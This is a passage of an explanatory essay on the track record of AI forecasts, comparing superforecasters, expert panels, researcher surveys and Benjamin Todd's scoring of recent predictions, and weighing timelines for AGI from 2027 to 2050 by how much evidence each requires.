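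If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts' figures. But the outcomes all depended on progress in the same kind of language model. If they overlapped completely, the chance of all four would be the lowest figure in each column, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The superforecasters did worse on either assumption, giving the four outcomes a probability between 4 and 65 times lower than the experts did.

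Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions because they expected less change. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

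Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did somewhat better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule. The tournament offers little help in deciding whom to believe about the long run, because participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views about risks by 2100.

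### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A survey 14 months earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

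When asked about occupations, the same researchers gave even odds that all of them would be fully automatable only by 2116, down from 2164 in the earlier survey. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better could presumably do every occupation too. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how people answer questions than of how AI will develop.

Turning the answers into a date also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If they average the curves, the early part of the result comes mostly from the people who expect AI soonest, so the 10 percent chance by 2027 may not describe the typical respondent.

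*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups they invited responded at similar rates. This eases the concern that optimists were more likely to respond, but it doesn't rule out that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. Any such bias has not made researchers too optimistic about recent progress.

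### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18.

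The table combines Todd's figures with one from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contest problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Expert panel: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
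| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The expert panel's figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR published the 3-hour result before everyone had answered the survey, so the panel's forecast for December was nearly out of date when the survey closed.

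Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than average but still far too low. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also says he thought about scores the wrong way. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one in a few doublings.

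The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a problem on that list, about the equations of fluid flow, Lighthill's subject. If the median wait were 30 years and the chance of success the same every year, the chance of success within 21 months would be about 4 percent. Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Todd himself had forecast only a 7 percent chance of such a success by December 2027.

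In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Read as a claim that such progress would not come soon, his dismissal was proved wrong in a little over a year. Todd quotes only those two words, though, so someone would need to check the original for conditions before adding it to a table.

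Forecasts about the economy did better. Todd and most of the other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### How the choice of period and questions changes the score

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, reaches almost the opposite verdict to Todd's. It counts one success, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site grades what it calls the loudest public predictions, and bold claims by company leaders attract more attention than a superforecaster's modest underestimate. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Either scorecard alone would mainly show which forecasts its compiler had picked.

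The date on which forecasts are scored matters as much. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before "but not much faster". There had been reasonable arguments that AI would by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Anyone scoring forecasts that month would have found the optimists wrong. Nine months later, the best model could complete tasks longer than METR could reliably measure.

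Todd's questions also overlap, because results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, task length and the Olympiad all improved with the same few models. Together they should count for little more than a single case, like the missile and the satellite, which both needed the same engine. One surprise, that the faster trend since 2024 continued, can therefore produce a long list of beaten forecasts. Benchmarks are also easier to beat than most goals because a computer can score them and companies can train for them.

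Question wording can mislead even a careful reader. The expert panel's members forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and their average answer was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected. A panellist could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect a quarter of the others to say it had happened.

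### The same errors as with weapons?

Until about 2020 the AI record looks much like the weapons record. Simon's forecasts were too early, as were those of the officers who expected pilotless aircraft to take over after 1945. The sceptics were right about timing, though Dreyfus was wrong about what computers could never do. Lighthill's technical objection, like Vannevar Bush's to the long-range missile, was sound under assumptions that later stopped holding. Computers became fast enough to search hundreds of millions of chess positions a second, and later programs learned which moves were worth examining.

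Since then, forecasts have mostly been too slow, including cautious ones from people with good track records. Only company leaders have been too early, and not by much. The weapons record has a smaller parallel. The intercontinental missile arrived six years ahead of the Air Force's 1953 plan because the bomb became lighter and funding increased. Forecasts that extended the old pace failed once the conditions behind it had changed. Forecasters made the same mistake about AI when they expected the faster trend to fade.

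The comparison is weaker for AGI. Every recent forecast that has been scored concerns a test, a revenue figure or a particular achievement, and forecasters have been predicting AGI too early for sixty years. People who underestimated progress on benchmarks might still be right that AGI is far off, if the abilities that benchmarks don't measure take much longer to develop.

### From 2027 to 2050

The range of dates informed people now give is very wide. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a scenario in which AI surpasses people during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates in both directions. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would keep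 over all its human programmers, where his median had been late 2029. His median changed little in August. In November, after METR's report on the pace of work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply, to a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028.

Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

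Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that they disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips, each generation using the chips better than the last, until years of progress take months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

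The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039. News reports tend to quote only the 2050 date. Including the 20 percent chance that they don't agree before 2100, the probability is about 40 percent by 2050 and reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

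Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the date matters as much as others think. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI will spread like earlier technologies unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. One could expect the technology to arrive early and still agree with him about its effects.

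### How much evidence each date needs

The historical rates give a common starting point for comparing these forecasts. The table uses Davidson's formula, counting from 1956, with first-trial probabilities of 1/300 and 1/20. The "evidence needed" is the required likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence about AI if the event will happen by the stated date, divided by its probability if the event will not.

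| Forecast | Chance given | Formula, 1/300 | Evidence needed | Formula, 1/20 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, by the end of 2027 | 35–65% | 0.3% | 200–690 times | 1.1% | 48–165 times |
| Erdil, by the end of 2040 | 50% | 3.7% | 26 times | 14% | 6 times |
| Expert panel, by the end of 2050 | about 40% | 6% | 10 times | 21% | 2½ times |

These forecasts define the goal differently, and Erdil's full automation may include physical work, which would make it harder to achieve than AGI. The panel's date needs only modest evidence, since anyone who thinks AGI is about as hard to develop as a typical weapon, and who finds the progress since 2012 even mildly encouraging, should forecast a date close to it. Erdil's date needs more evidence, but the last few years could easily provide it.

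The AI Futures Project's forecast needs much stronger evidence, and beaten benchmarks may not be the right kind. The tournament results favoured the experts' expectations over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 4 and 65, so a few results can shift the odds a long way. But they support fast progress in general, and Erdil, who knows about the same results, still expects full automation in 2040. Separating 2027 from 2040 requires evidence about whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, which is why METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic shifted the AI Futures Project's forecast so much.

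Kokotajlo's forecast is closer to Erdil's than to the historical rates. Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance, and raising that to an even chance takes evidence only four to nine times as likely if the singularity is coming as if it is not. Some of that evidence should exist by the end of 2027. Erdil expects that within the next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. But if companies or governments deliberately slow development, the absence of superintelligence in 2027 would not settle the argument.
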